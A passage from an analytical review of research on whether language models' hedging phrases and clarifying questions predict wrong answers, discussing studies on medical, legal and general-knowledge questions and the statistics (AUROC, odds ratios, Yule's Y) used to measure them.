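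The measure of how much the model hedged barely changed with training, from 0.40 to 0.42. Hedged steps were about 24 percentage points more likely to be wrong than unhedged ones both before and after training, so the hedges still helped to rank steps by how likely they were to be wrong. But after training, hedged and unhedged steps were each about 20 points more likely to be wrong than before. Someone used to the original model would see about as much hedging as before and trust the unhedged steps too much.

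### What a reader can conclude

The MRI and rare-disease results are compatible, but neither confirms the other, because Radau looked for hedges in the answers people would read, while Singh and colleagues counted self-corrections in the reasoning that came before. The location of a hedge can matter. In *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026) found that hedges in the reasoning given with a diagnosis were a better sign of error than hedges in the diagnosis itself.

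Readers deciding which MRI answers to check would do better to go by the subject than by the hedges. Someone who checked every GPT-5.4 answer in the two GE categories against the manual would check 41% of the answers and catch 70% of the errors. On the rare diseases, the three models are wrong so often that any diagnosis from them needs checking, whether or not it contains a "wait" or a "could be". A simple text search that returned the diagnosis of the most similar training case was right 39% of the time, twice as often as the best of the models.

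## Unprompted hedging in a pre-registered study of five models

Sadi and colleagues registered their main hypotheses in advance and published hedge rates for right and wrong answers, which the MRI and rare-disease studies didn't do. They used 142 factual questions, mostly on general knowledge, geography and common misconceptions, with 28 on clinical knowledge and 2 on law.

Each model received each question in two forms, one complete and one without the main referent, the person or thing the question is about. For example, the complete question might ask which tribe Geronimo belonged to, while the other form asks which tribe "he" belonged to. The correct answer is still Apache, but the model can either ask who is meant or guess.

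The five models were Google's Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. All are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Nobody asked them how sure they were, so any hedges were unprompted.

Two raters marked the replies and classed their wording as hedged, qualified or assertive. "Unhedged" answers are those classed as qualified or assertive. In 251 of the 1,420 replies, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer. The counts for the other 1,169 are calculated from the published percentages.

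| Form of question | Wrong answers | Wrong and hedged | Right answers | Right and hedged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 273 | 61 (22.3%) | 425 | 35 (8.2%) | 0.57 |
| Referent removed | 245 | 67 (27.3%) | 226 | 37 (16.4%) | 0.55 |
| Both | 518 | 128 (24.7%) | 651 | 72 (11.1%) | 0.57 |

The models hedged more than twice as often when they were wrong as when they were right, but 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, and unhedged answers were wrong 40.2% of the time. The published AUROC, which uses all three levels of wording, is 0.56, a little better than the 0.50 that Radau found for MRI questions.

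### Why a clear difference can be a poor warning

Sadi and colleagues found that the odds of a hedge were 2.45 times as high on a wrong answer as on a right one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.53 to 3.93. They estimated this with a mixed-effects model, a regression that accounts for each question and each model having many answers. If hedging and error were unrelated, a result at least this extreme would turn up in about one in 5,000 such studies.

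That figure only concerns whether a link exists, but readers also need to know how many of the wrong answers contain a hedge. Out of 100 typical answers in this study, 44 are wrong and 17 contain a hedge. A reader who checks those 17 will find 11 errors and miss the other 33. Checking 17 answers at random would find 7 or 8 errors.

Medical statisticians know this problem well. Pepe, Janes and colleagues (2005), in *Limitations of the Odds Ratio*, show how an odds ratio depends on the two rates behind it. With *w* and *r* again standing for the hedge rates on wrong and right answers, their formula is

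odds ratio = [*w*/(1 − *w*)] × [(1 − *r*)/*r*].

The rates here give an odds ratio of about 2.6, before any adjustment for repeated questions. Pepe and colleagues point out that a test with an odds ratio of 3 that wrongly flags 10% of healthy people will detect only about 25% of the sick. Hedges appear in right and wrong answers at almost exactly these rates. To catch 80% of wrong answers while flagging 10% of right ones, hedges would need an odds ratio of 4 × 9 = 36.

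A weak signal can also make people's decisions worse. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) studied a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI model has to pick it out. They showed 210 people recorded moves, usually without showing them the board, and asked whether they would accept each move.

| Message from the AI | Accepted wrong moves | Accepted right moves |
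|---|---|---|
| Describes the chosen piece | 57% | 79% |
| Adds a hedge on about half of the wrong moves and no right ones | 36% | 74% |
| Adds a hedge when the model's own uncertainty is high | 50% | 60% |

For the second row, the researchers used the correct answers to decide which moves to hedge, but a real system wouldn't have those answers. The hedges in the third row were based on an uncertainty score with an AUROC of about 0.55, close to that of the hedges in *Wrong with Confidence*. Compared with a plain description, these hedges led people to reject 7 more wrong moves in every 100, but also 19 more right ones. The harm might be smaller with ordinary hedges, since the rule used for the third row hedged about half of all moves.

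### Removing the referent

In *What Makes a Good Query?*, Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026) had already analysed 369,837 real queries and found that underspecified ones tended to produce more hallucinations, or fabricated claims. But people may also leave out more details when they ask about difficult things, so the difficulty could explain the hallucinations. Asking the same question with and without the details removes that explanation.

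In Sadi and colleagues' study, removing the referent from a question raised the error rate from 39.1% to 52.0%. The same model answered both forms of a question in 469 cases. It was right only on the complete form in 97 of these and only on the incomplete form in 20.

If models hedged when they were guessing, they should have hedged much more often in wrong answers to incomplete questions than in wrong answers to complete ones. The rates were 27.3% and 22.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 1.34, p = 0.27). The p-value implies a confidence interval of roughly 0.8 to 2.3 for the odds ratio, so the study can't rule out a sizeable increase. The comparison was exploratory and had not been pre-registered.

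Hedging on right answers doubled, from 8.2% to 16.4%. The models therefore became somewhat more cautious when the referent was missing, but the extra hedges didn't help separate right guesses from wrong ones. Unhedged answers also became less trustworthy, with 35% wrong on complete questions and 49% wrong on incomplete ones.

Only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions named the referent they assumed or mentioned that something was missing. Doing either would often help the user more than a hedge. A user who meant someone else would notice the misunderstanding on reading "assuming you mean Sitting Bull", but not on reading "probably Lakota".

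### Clarifying questions in place of hedges

The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on 33.7% of the incomplete prompts (239 of 710), compared with 12 of the 710 complete ones. They hedged about equally often on both, in 104 answers to incomplete prompts and 96 answers to complete ones. Overall, they showed some visible caution on 48% of incomplete prompts and 15% of complete ones, and a study that counted only hedges would have missed nearly all of that difference.

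If the models asked for clarification on the prompts they were most likely to get wrong, fewer errors would be left for the hedges to predict, which could make the hedges look less informative than they are. However, the models answered 98% of the complete questions, and the AUROC on those questions was still only 0.57.

Su and Cardie (2026) found fewer clarifying questions in *Knowing but Not Showing*. They gave ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, questions such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version. Even the models that asked for clarification most often did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. When told to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised more than half of the ambiguous ones, though many also called clear questions ambiguous. One likely reason for the gap between 5% and 33.7% is that a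 model can give a sensible answer about one *Annie* film, whereas a question about an unnamed "he" is obviously incomplete.

The puzzle experiments also suggest that models respond mainly to visible gaps in a request. When Poelitz and colleagues made the instructions vaguer, the models placed fewer pieces. When the researchers instead added similar-looking pieces, errors rose sharply, but the models held back about as rarely as before. The models asked for clarification on 3.5% (GPT-4.1) to 16.7% (GPT-5) of turns, usually about a particular piece, and used generic hedges on fewer than 1%.

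GPT-5 asked on 22.3% of the turns where the AI in the original recordings had chosen the wrong piece and 11.1% of those where it had chosen correctly. Its asking predicted these errors with an AUROC of 0.56, no better than the hedges in *Wrong with Confidence*. When the researchers described the board in text instead of showing an image, the difference between the two rates was too small to distinguish from chance.

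Models differ greatly in how often they ask for missing information in medical cases. *PSEBench* (2026) gave models 1,362 patient-safety cases, each missing a fact that they could request. Models from the Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.5 families typically asked one question per case. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, one of the five models in the pre-registered study, often didn't ask, and three models specialised for medicine almost never did.

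In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) cut off the second half of the user's last message in medical conversations. A panel of AI judges decided that 76% of 50 sampled replies handled the missing information appropriately, by qualifying the answer, asking a question or otherwise not overcommitting. Three doctors, including Afrasyab, judged 54% appropriate by majority verdict. The measure doesn't separate hedges from questions, and some of the shortened messages were still answerable. But the difference between the two results shows how much a model's apparent caution can depend on who is judging.

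One explanation for the guessing is how developers test models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that most benchmarks give no credit for saying "I don't know" or asking for more context, so a model scores higher by guessing. This explains the guesses better than it explains the missing hedges, because a grader who checks only whether the answer is right should accept "probably Apache" as readily as "Apache".

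### Could topic explain the 0.56?

Specialist questions had an error rate of 57.4%, compared with 34.0% for general ones. If the models also hedged more on specialist questions, pooling the two groups could account for some or all of the link between hedging and error. Neither the paper nor its appendix gives hedge rates by domain, but Sadi and colleagues published the individual labels with the paper, so other researchers could calculate these rates.

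The published figures limit how much of the link between hedging and error could be due to topic. They imply about 514 specialist answers, of which 295 were wrong, and 655 general ones, of which 223 were wrong. If all 200 hedges were on specialist answers but unrelated to whether those answers were right, about 115 would fall on wrong answers, for an AUROC of 0.545. The actual number was 128, for an AUROC of 0.568. Under the less extreme assumption that the models hedged three times as often on specialist answers as on general ones, topic alone would produce an AUROC of only 0.52. The split between specialist and general questions therefore probably explains some of the link, but not all of it.

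Mixing the five models is an unlikely cause, because the two that hedged the largest shares of their wrong answers, Gemma 4 (39%) and Qwen (29%), had slightly lower error rates than the average.

Differences between individual questions are harder to dismiss. On complete questions, the error rate was 18.4% for trivia, 45.3% for common misconceptions, 58.3% for clinical knowledge and 64.4% for geography, which the study counts as a general subject. The geography figure is high partly because 14 questions in the study came from multiple-choice exams and referred to options the models couldn't see, as in "Which of the following...".

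The models gave 61 answers to the complete forms of those 14 questions, and 56 were wrong, a fifth of all the wrong answers to complete questions. A model may well hedge when the options are missing, which would link hedging to error for a reason that rarely arises in normal use. Sadi and colleagues recalculated the error rates without these questions, but not the hedge rates.

Adjusting the regression for repeated questions and models usually moves an odds ratio further from 1 if the effect is the same on every question. The odds ratio rose from 1.69 to 4.12 for the missing referent and from 2.61 to 7.42 for specialist subjects, but for hedging it fell from about 2.64 to 2.45. Part of the raw link between hedging and error therefore probably came from questions where the models both hedged more and made more errors.

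In a separate test in the same study, caution depended much more on the setting. The researchers asked safety questions, on subjects such as ladders and grease fires, and found caveats in 90.8% of replies to an anonymous user, 94.4% for a user who claimed to be a physician, 89.6% for a researcher and 99.2% for a patient. The patient's message included the words "just prescribed this" even when the question was about a ladder, so the mention of a prescription may have caused the increase. These caveats do not hedge particular claims, and they are too common to distinguish wrong replies from correct ones.

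### Weaknesses in the labels and the sample

The raters did not fully agree on the hedge labels until their second attempt, and their definitions put some weak hedges in the "qualified" level. If those weak hedges were more common on wrong answers, the true link between hedging and error is stronger than the table suggests. The raters could also see whether the question was complete, which might have affected how they judged the wording. Only 600 of the study's 5,620 replies, a total that includes the separate tests, were scored by both raters.

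The audit that corrected 247 labels also changed the results considerably. If all 251 clarification requests and refusals had counted as errors, the error rate on incomplete questions would have been 68% instead of 52%. If they had also counted as hedges, the AUROC would have been about 0.69. The corrected labels are better, but the researchers corrected them after scoring.

The models also ran at low reasoning settings, so they reasoned little before answering. More reasoning might make hedges more useful. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-5's hedges became more informative when it reasoned more. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) reports that models' stated confidence becomes better calibrated as they reason, although forcing them to continue for longer doesn't necessarily help. Tao, Yeh and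 colleagues also tested gpt-oss-120b on three sets of factual questions. The AUROC of its hedges ranged from 0.47 to 0.68, so a single figure for a model may not carry over to other questions.

The study included no proprietary models and provides little evidence about medicine. The five models could give at most 140 answers to the complete versions of the 28 clinical questions. An AUROC calculated from those answers would have a margin of error of at least ±0.06, about the size of the effect in the whole study. The clinical questions are also exam questions, not ones patients would ask about their own symptoms. For law, the study had nine answers to complete questions, five of them wrong.

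## Whether the same phrase means the same in medicine, law and general knowledge

A model's "probably" can be useful even if it doesn't mean what a person's "probably" does. If a colleague says "maybe" when she is nearly sure, people who know her learn to hear it as a yes. Readers could also learn that when a particular model says "probably", its answers are right 90% of the time. But that only works if the figure stays near 90% across subjects. If it were 90% in medicine and 60% in law, readers would have to know how good the model was at each subject before they could learn anything from the word.

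Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) test this defence in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*. They accept that people and models may read a phrase differently, and ask only whether each model uses the phrase consistently.

### The accuracy of a phrase

Their basic measure is marker accuracy, which they call marker confidence. Take a marker *W*, a dataset *D* and a model *M*, and let *Q* be the questions in *D* that *M* answers using *W*. Then

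marker accuracy = (1/|*Q*|) × Σ 1[*M* answers *q* correctly],

where |*Q*| is the number of such questions, the sum runs over every question *q* in *Q*, and the bracket counts 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For example, GPT-4o used "fairly certain" in 31 answers on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions such as whether a banana can get a virus. Liu and colleagues report that 20 of them were right, for a marker accuracy of 64.5%. With so few answers, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 79%.

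The study covers seven models from 2024: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, three sizes of Qwen 2.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. One of its seven datasets is medical (MedMCQA, multiple-choice questions) and one is legal (CaseHOLD, which asks for the holding, or legal ruling, of a cited case). BoolQ, StrategyQA and CSQA cover general facts and common sense, GSM8K is school maths turned into yes/no questions, and MMLU mixes exam questions from 57 subjects.

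Each model was prompted to give its choice and add exactly one epistemic marker to show how confident it was. Each model then identified the markers in its own answers, and answers without one were grouped separately. Because the models were asked to express their confidence, a "probably" that appears unprompted in a long chat reply may behave differently.

| Measure | Average | Range across models |
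|---|---|---|
| Calibration error within a dataset | 8.17% | 4.78% to 10.58% |
| Calibration error across datasets | 17.73% | 10.40% to 24.81% |
| Calibration error of numerical confidence | 16.60% | 7.56% to 24.46% |
| Spread of one marker's accuracy across datasets | 23.43% | 15.72% to 31.29% |
| Spread between markers within a dataset | 19.84% | 14.30% to 23.83% |
| Rank correlation of markers between datasets | 0.21 | 0.11 to 0.37 |
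| Correlation of marker accuracy with dataset accuracy | 0.76 | 0.61 to 0.88 |

For the calibration errors, Liu and colleagues measured each marker's accuracy on one set of questions, used it to predict the accuracy of answers containing that marker on another set, and averaged the gaps between predicted and actual accuracy. The predictions were off by about 8 percentage points on new questions from the same dataset and about 18 on questions from a different dataset. The latter is slightly worse than asking the model for its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. The two spreads are standard deviations divided by the mean. The rank correlation compares the order of the markers, from least to most accurate, in two datasets. It is 1 if the orders match and around 0 if they are unrelated.

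A rule that ignored the wording would probably have a calibration error below 8%. Giving every answer the dataset's average accuracy as its confidence would bring the error close to zero on new questions of the same kind. The same rule would fail across datasets whenever the model was more accurate on one than another. Liu and colleagues don't report how this rule would have done, so the rise from 8% to 18% could come largely from differences in accuracy between datasets and have little to do with the phrases.

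### Even an informative phrase moves with the dataset

The correlation of 0.76 means that answers marked with a phrase such as "fairly certain" tend to be more accurate in datasets where the model is more accurate overall. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that markers are fragile. But phrases that do carry information would also produce such a correlation, for the same reason that the row figures in a two-by-two table change with the difficulty of the questions. The correlation therefore doesn't show that a phrase adds nothing to knowing the topic.

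The table below shows three invented markers. Each keeps the same link to error in every dataset, and only the model's overall accuracy changes.

| Overall accuracy | Accuracy of a marker twice as common on right answers | Accuracy of a marker equally common on both | Accuracy of a marker three times as common on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 50% | 25% |
| 65% | 79% | 65% | 38% |
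| 80% | 89% | 80% | 57% |

The accuracy of all three markers correlates almost perfectly with overall accuracy, although one marker is useless and the other two are fairly good signals. The correlation of 0.76 does rule out the strong version of the defence, that "fairly certain" means, say, 80% everywhere. The accuracy of such a marker would not correlate with the dataset's overall accuracy, because the model would use the marker less often where it knew less. Whether a phrase helps someone who already knows the topic depends on how far apart the markers' accuracies are within one dataset.

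Liu and colleagues measured that spread at 19.84%, but much of it may be chance. They included any marker that a model used at least ten times, and they estimate that ten uses give its accuracy only to within plus or minus 23 points. If every marker had a true accuracy of 70% and appeared ten times, chance alone would produce a spread of about 21%. The spread fell to 13.75% when they required at least 50 uses, and to 12.24% with at least 100. Some of that drop may not be due to chance, because the higher thresholds exclude rare phrases such as "unsure", which could be the most informative. The spread of a single marker's accuracy across datasets hardly changed, and was 23.90% with at least 100 uses. Among common markers, then, accuracy varies about twice as much across datasets as across phrases.

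Markers with a spread of 12% can still help somewhat to tell right answers from wrong ones. If they averaged 70% accuracy, that spread would be about 9 points. If a model used just two phrases equally often, and its answers were right 61% of the time with one and 79% with the other, the AUROC would be about 0.61. GPT-4o's common markers had a smaller spread, 7.29%, and the same calculation gives 0.56, which happens to match what Sadi and colleagues found for unprompted hedges. These figures are rough, since real models use some phrases far more than others and chance still inflates the spread a little.

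Liu and colleagues also report that only 4 of their 49 combinations of model and dataset included a marker with an accuracy below 10%, which they call a significant failure to express uncertainty. That seems too harsh. A model that guesses will get about half of yes/no questions right, and about a quarter of questions with four options, so even a phrase it used only when guessing would have an accuracy well above 10%.

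### The order of the phrases

A reader has to know which phrase is the better sign to use a difference of 9 points. The rank correlation of 0.21 suggests that the better phrase often changes from one dataset to the next. Chance could reorder markers that are close together, but the correlation stayed about as low when Liu and colleagues kept only markers with at least 50 uses (0.23) or 100 uses (0.21). For Llama, it fell slightly below zero.

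They also compared two sets of maths questions, the easy GSM8K and the much harder MATH-500. The rank correlation was 0.38 for the smallest Qwen model and 0.26 for Mistral, and they conclude that a difference in difficulty is enough to disrupt the order. That's fair, but both figures are more than twice the same model's average across all the datasets (0.12 and 0.11). Keeping the subject fixed seems to have made the order more consistent, although two models and one pair of datasets are weak evidence.

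Across the seven models, the accuracy of answers containing a given phrase varied less between datasets when the model was more accurate overall (correlation −0.88). Liu and colleagues attribute this to a better grasp of the phrases, but the correlation may be partly arithmetic. If a model gets nearly everything right, its accuracy is close to 100% whichever phrase it uses, which leaves little room for variation.

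### Medicine and law

None of this compares medicine directly with law. The calibration error across datasets is an average over 42 pairs, and only two of them link MedMCQA and CaseHOLD, one in each direction. Liu and colleagues show the accuracy of "probably", "presumably", "seems" and "quite certainly" in each dataset for GPT-4o, and of four other phrases for the largest Qwen model, but only as colours on a chart, without exact values for either subject.

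Liu and colleagues also tested how well a phrase's accuracy on earlier questions predicts its accuracy on new ones from the same dataset. Averaged across the models, the prediction was off by 6.25 points for MedMCQA and 9.53 for CaseHOLD. Both errors are lower than those for StrategyQA (14.42) and MMLU (15.97), which mix many subjects. They argue that a phrase's accuracy is more stable within a single field. Chance is another possible reason for StrategyQA's higher error, because it had only 229 test questions, compared with 2,422 for MedMCQA and 2,099 for CaseHOLD.

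A list of phrase accuracies based on medical exam questions would probably hold up on more questions from the same exam. It can't be expected to hold for legal questions, or even for much harder medical questions. The datasets also differ in format. Answers to yes/no questions are easier to guess than answers to multiple-choice questions, which by itself would change the accuracy of every phrase.

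### Comparing a phrase with the model's own consistency

Marker accuracy depends on whether the model's answers are correct, which the model may be unable to detect. A fairer test of consistency might be whether "probably" always reflects the same level of internal confidence, even when the answer is wrong. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, ran this test on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

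To estimate how confident a model is in a sentence, they put the same question to it 20 more times and had another model check whether each new reply agreed with the sentence. Agreement counts 0, contradiction counts 1 and an unclear case counts 0.5. The confidence in the sentence *s* is

conf(*s*) = 1 − (sum of the 20 scores)/20.

If 15 replies agree, 3 contradict the sentence and 2 are unclear, the confidence is 1 − 4/20 = 0.80. Marker internal confidence is the average over all the sentences in which the model uses a given marker:

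marker internal confidence = (1/*S*) × Σ conf(*s*),

where *S* is the number of those sentences. As in the earlier study, the prompt told the models to hedge, with no more than one marker per sentence. On a sample of 300 cases, the checking model agreed with human annotators 98% of the time.

None of the 11 datasets is purely medical or legal, though MMLU includes questions on both subjects. The rest range from PopQA, which covers people and works that are often obscure, to SciQ, a set of school science questions.

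Within a dataset, a phrase's average confidence differed from the model's confidence in a particular sentence by 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. When Liu and Cohan applied the average from one dataset to another, the difference was 0.12 to 0.29. Averaged over the 13 models, the difference rose from about 0.12 to about 0.20, so here too the phrases were a good deal less reliable when the dataset changed.

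Liu and Cohan also publish values for single phrases, which makes the effect easier to see. These are for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B.

| Phrase | PopQA | SimpleQA (hard facts) | MMLU | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| probably | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| likely | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| might | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| possibly | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

On average, the model is more confident when it says "possibly" about school science than when it says "probably" about an obscure film. Across the 66 averages for six phrases in all 11 datasets, the dataset accounts for about 80% of the variation and the phrase for only about 11%. As with marker accuracy, some of the variation between datasets would occur even if the phrases were informative, because the model is less confident about obscure films however it words the answer.

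The order of the phrases isn't random, though. "Probably" ranks above "possibly" in all 11 datasets, but the size of the gap varies. When the task was to spot made-up claims, "probably" averaged 0.67 and "possibly" 0.24. On MMLU the averages were 0.94 and 0.85, and single sentences varied around them by more than the gap (standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.17), so a reader would learn very little from seeing "possibly" in one MMLU answer.

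The same narrowness appeared in most models. The typical spread between phrases within a dataset was 8% to 29% of the mean. Liu and Cohan point out that the models' confidence in single sentences usually ranged from 0 to 1, so there was room for the phrases to differ more. But a range doesn't show how often the extremes occur. If most sentences score near 1, the phrases' averages will all be close to 1 however the model uses them.

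Bunching also makes the errors look better than they are. When all of a model's phrases have almost the same average confidence, any of them predicts the model's confidence closely, so the wording adds almost nothing to the prediction. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest errors, 0.08 within a dataset and 0.12 across datasets, but it also tied for the narrowest spread.

Prompting didn't fix the problem. Liu and Cohan told four of the models that they had excellent awareness of their own uncertainty. Earlier work had found that this instruction brought hedges closer to how people read them. The spread between phrases shrank in all four models, from 29% to 13% in Llama 3.1 8B.

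### Much of the stable order is hedging versus not hedging

On ranking, much of the newer study's support for the defence depends on counting "no hedge" as a marker. With it included, the rank correlation between datasets had a median of 0.77 across the 13 models, compared with an average of 0.21 in the 2025 study. When Liu and Cohan removed it, the correlation fell for 11 of the 13 models and the median dropped to 0.39. For GPT-5 it fell from 0.83 to 0.33, and for Gemini 3 Flash from 0.76 to 0.03.

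A single item can have this much influence because the lists are short. If five of a model's markers appear in both datasets, with plain answers always ranked first and the other four in random order, the average rank correlation is still 0.50. Most models seem closer to this pattern than to a real scale from "possibly" to "almost certain". The exceptions were Llama 3.3 70B and the small Qwen3-1.7B, whose correlations stayed at about 0.8 without the plain answers.

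If the contrast between a hedged and a plain answer is the most stable part of the signal, researchers lose less than they might expect by recording only whether each answer is hedged, and readers have little reason to put weight on whether a model wrote "likely" or "probably".

### Confident answers can be wrong

Even a phrase that perfectly matches a model's internal confidence does not show whether the answer is true. If a model has learned a wrong dose from its training data, it may give that dose 20 times out of 20. Its internal confidence is then 1, and "certainly" would report it faithfully. Liu and Cohan acknowledge this and present their measure as a test of faithfulness, separate from accuracy. Their charts suggest that wrong answers tended to contain phrases with lower internal confidence than right answers did, but Liu and Cohan give no AUROC for this relationship.

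Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, describe a medical case in which the consistency of a model's answers was a better guide to its accuracy than its wording. The question described a man with stomach pain, weight loss and swollen feet, and the correct answer was an overgrowth of mucus-producing cells in the stomach. They sampled five answers from DeepSeek-V3.1. The model attributed the symptoms to the hormone gastrin in three answers and to an autoimmune disease in one, and only one answer was correct, so the disagreement correctly indicated low confidence. But when they told the model to include phrases of uncertainty, it wrote that it was "fairly confident" in the autoimmune explanation, which wasn't among the question's four options.

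### Phrase values for medical and science questions

Duan and colleagues return to correctness and try to work out what each phrase is worth for each model. Their method, VOCAL, gives every phrase a score between 0 and 1. The score of an answer, *c*, is the average of the scores of the phrases in it. The method then adjusts the phrase scores to make

−*z* log *c* − (1 − *z*) log(1 − *c*)

as small as possible on average, where *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If every answer contained a single phrase, the best score for a phrase would be its marker accuracy. The method also pulls together the scores of phrases with similar spelling, so that rare phrases can borrow from common ones.

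The scores were fitted on 300 questions from each dataset. The datasets include SciQ and MedQA, which has questions from US medical licensing exams. Only three phrases appear in both of the lists published for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model.

| Phrase | GPT-3.5 Turbo, MedQA | GPT-3.5 Turbo, SciQ | GPT-4o, SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| pretty sure | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| I think | 0.908 | 0.720 | 0.710 |
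| not completely confident | 0.003 | 0.760 | not listed |

Taken literally, "not completely confident" would mean that a medical answer is almost certainly wrong but a science answer has a three-in-four chance of being right. The phrase would then be an excellent warning in medicine and nearly useless in science.

The medical values are too extreme to trust, however. Of the 40 phrases in the MedQA list, 34 have a score above 0.99 or below 0.04. "Likely" scores 0.997 and "highly likely" 0.008. Duan and colleagues don't say how many answers contained each phrase, and with 300 questions many phrases must have been rare. An answer often contains several phrases, and the scoring can attribute the whole result, right or wrong, to a rare one that happened to be in it. In the SciQ list for GPT-4o, eight of the 23 phrases, including "because" and "very likely", have exactly the same score, 0.355.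 That probably means there was too little data to tell them apart.

"Because" isn't a hedge, and neither are many other phrases on the MedQA list, such as "best course of action" (1.000) and "important" (0.000). A model is likely to write "best course of action" when the question is about treatment. If GPT-3.5 Turbo was better at treatment questions than at others, the phrase would get a high score without expressing any confidence. Scores fitted this way can therefore track the type of question, even within a single exam.

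The method found some signal on new SciQ questions, where the scores had an AUROC of 0.700 for GPT-4o and 0.717 for the largest Qwen model in the study. A list learned from one model's SciQ answers also worked on another model's, with AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.72, so different models seem to use the phrases in broadly similar ways on the same kind of question. Duan and colleagues report no test of a list learned on one dataset and applied to another, so their results don't show whether a list learned from science questions would work in medicine.

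Such lists also take work to make. In one experiment, the AUROC rose from about 0.52 with 100 marked questions to 0.60 with 500. A hospital could collect that many for one model and one kind of question, but would have to start again when either changed. A patient has no such list and will read "likely" roughly as people did in the psychology studies that Duan and colleagues combined, where it meant a probability of about 66% on average, whereas GPT-4o's fitted score for the word on SciQ was 0.

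## How subject and conversational setting change hedging on questions of fact

People hedge for reasons other than doubt. An employee who is sure that a meeting is on Tuesday may still tell the boss, "I might be wrong, but I think it's Tuesday." If language models have learned this habit from human writing, their hedging could change with the situation even when their chance of error doesn't. Asking them the same questions in different settings is one way to check.

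In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) asked six commercial models the same 250 questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge dataset, in nine conversational settings. The models were Claude 3.5 Haiku, Command R+, DeepSeek Chat, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Mistral Medium. In the neutral setting, each model simply answered the questions. In the other eight, it played a part, such as an employee answering a boss, a suspect answering an interrogator, a child answering a parent or a citizen answering a monarch.

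The instructions let the models express their confidence as a percentage, use hedges or other markers, or do neither. Hedging was therefore optional, but the instructions had suggested it.

### The same questions with different listeners

In the neutral setting, most models used only words, only percentages or neither to express certainty. When they played a citizen in front of a monarch, they almost always expressed some degree of certainty, often with both words and a percentage, although the instructions said to pick one.

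The questions were identical, so neither their topic nor their difficulty can explain the change. The role may have affected accuracy, for example if a model playing a child answered as a child would, and Ulmer and colleagues don't report accuracy for each setting. But it's hard to see why a model would answer trivia questions much less accurately when speaking to a monarch.

The result doesn't show that the models hedged more, though, because "I am certain, Your Majesty" and "perhaps, Your Majesty" both count as expressions of certainty. Besides naming a listener, the role descriptions also told the model how to answer. The scientist had to answer "with scientific precision and evidence", and the suspect had to avoid raising suspicion. A model that follows such instructions is writing dialogue for a character, and it might not change its wording for a real user who was a boss.

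Research on people gives some reason to expect these effects. In the studies that Ulmer and colleagues review, people hedge more when they speak to someone of higher status and when the consequences are serious, as with a bad financial decision. Listeners take this into account, reading "possible" as more likely when it refers to deafness than to insomnia, even if the two are equally common. A model trained on text in which people hedge out of tact could hedge more on medical questions, whether or not its answers were likely to be wrong.

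### Yule's Y

Ulmer and colleagues compared answers containing weakeners with answers containing strengtheners to see whether these markers matched correctness. They used Yule's Y, a measure of association for two-by-two tables. In an invented example, 90 of a model's 250 answers contain either a weakener or a strengthener.

| | Wrong | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Weakener | *a* = 20 | *b* = 20 |
| Strengthener | *c* = 10 | *d* = 40 |

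The standard formula is

*Y* = (√(*ad*) − √(*bc*)) / (√(*ad*) + √(*bc*)).

Here √(20 × 40) is 28.3 and √(20 × 10) is 14.1, so *Y* = 14.1/42.4 = 0.33. A value of 1 means that every weakener is on a wrong answer and every strengthener on a right one, 0 means no link, and −1 means the reverse of the ideal pattern. Y is another way of writing the odds ratio, *OR* = *ad*/*bc*:

*Y* = (√*OR* − 1) / (√*OR* + 1).

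The odds ratio in the example is 4. For comparison, Sadi and colleagues found a raw odds ratio of about 2.64 between hedging and error, which corresponds to a Y of about 0.24, although they compared hedged answers with all the others.

Ulmer and colleagues print a different formula, which multiplies the two cells in the same row:

(√(*ab*) − √(*cd*)) / (√(*ab*) + √(*cd*)).

For the table above, the printed formula gives (20 − 20)/40 = 0, so the link does not show up. If the strengtheners were on 10 wrong answers and 10 right ones, there would be no link, but the printed formula would give 0.33. If the markers were used perfectly, *b* and *c* would both be zero and the formula would become 0/0. The printed formula may be a misprint, since the paper's explanation of what 1 and −1 mean fits the standard formula. But if the calculations used the printed version, the results would largely reflect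 whether weakeners or strengtheners were more common.

### Why the values can look extreme

Across models and settings, the reported values of Y range from perfect use of the markers to a reversed pattern. This range may exaggerate the differences, because a single empty cell is enough to make Y equal 1 or −1.

Suppose a model gives 60 answers with strengtheners, 45 right and 15 wrong, and only two with weakeners. If the weakeners are unrelated to correctness, each of those two answers also has a 25% chance of being wrong. Both will be right 56% of the time, which gives Y = −1, and both will be wrong 6% of the time, which gives Y = 1. In the remaining 38% of cases, one is right and one is wrong, and Y = 0.27. Uninformative weakeners would therefore produce an extreme score more often than not.

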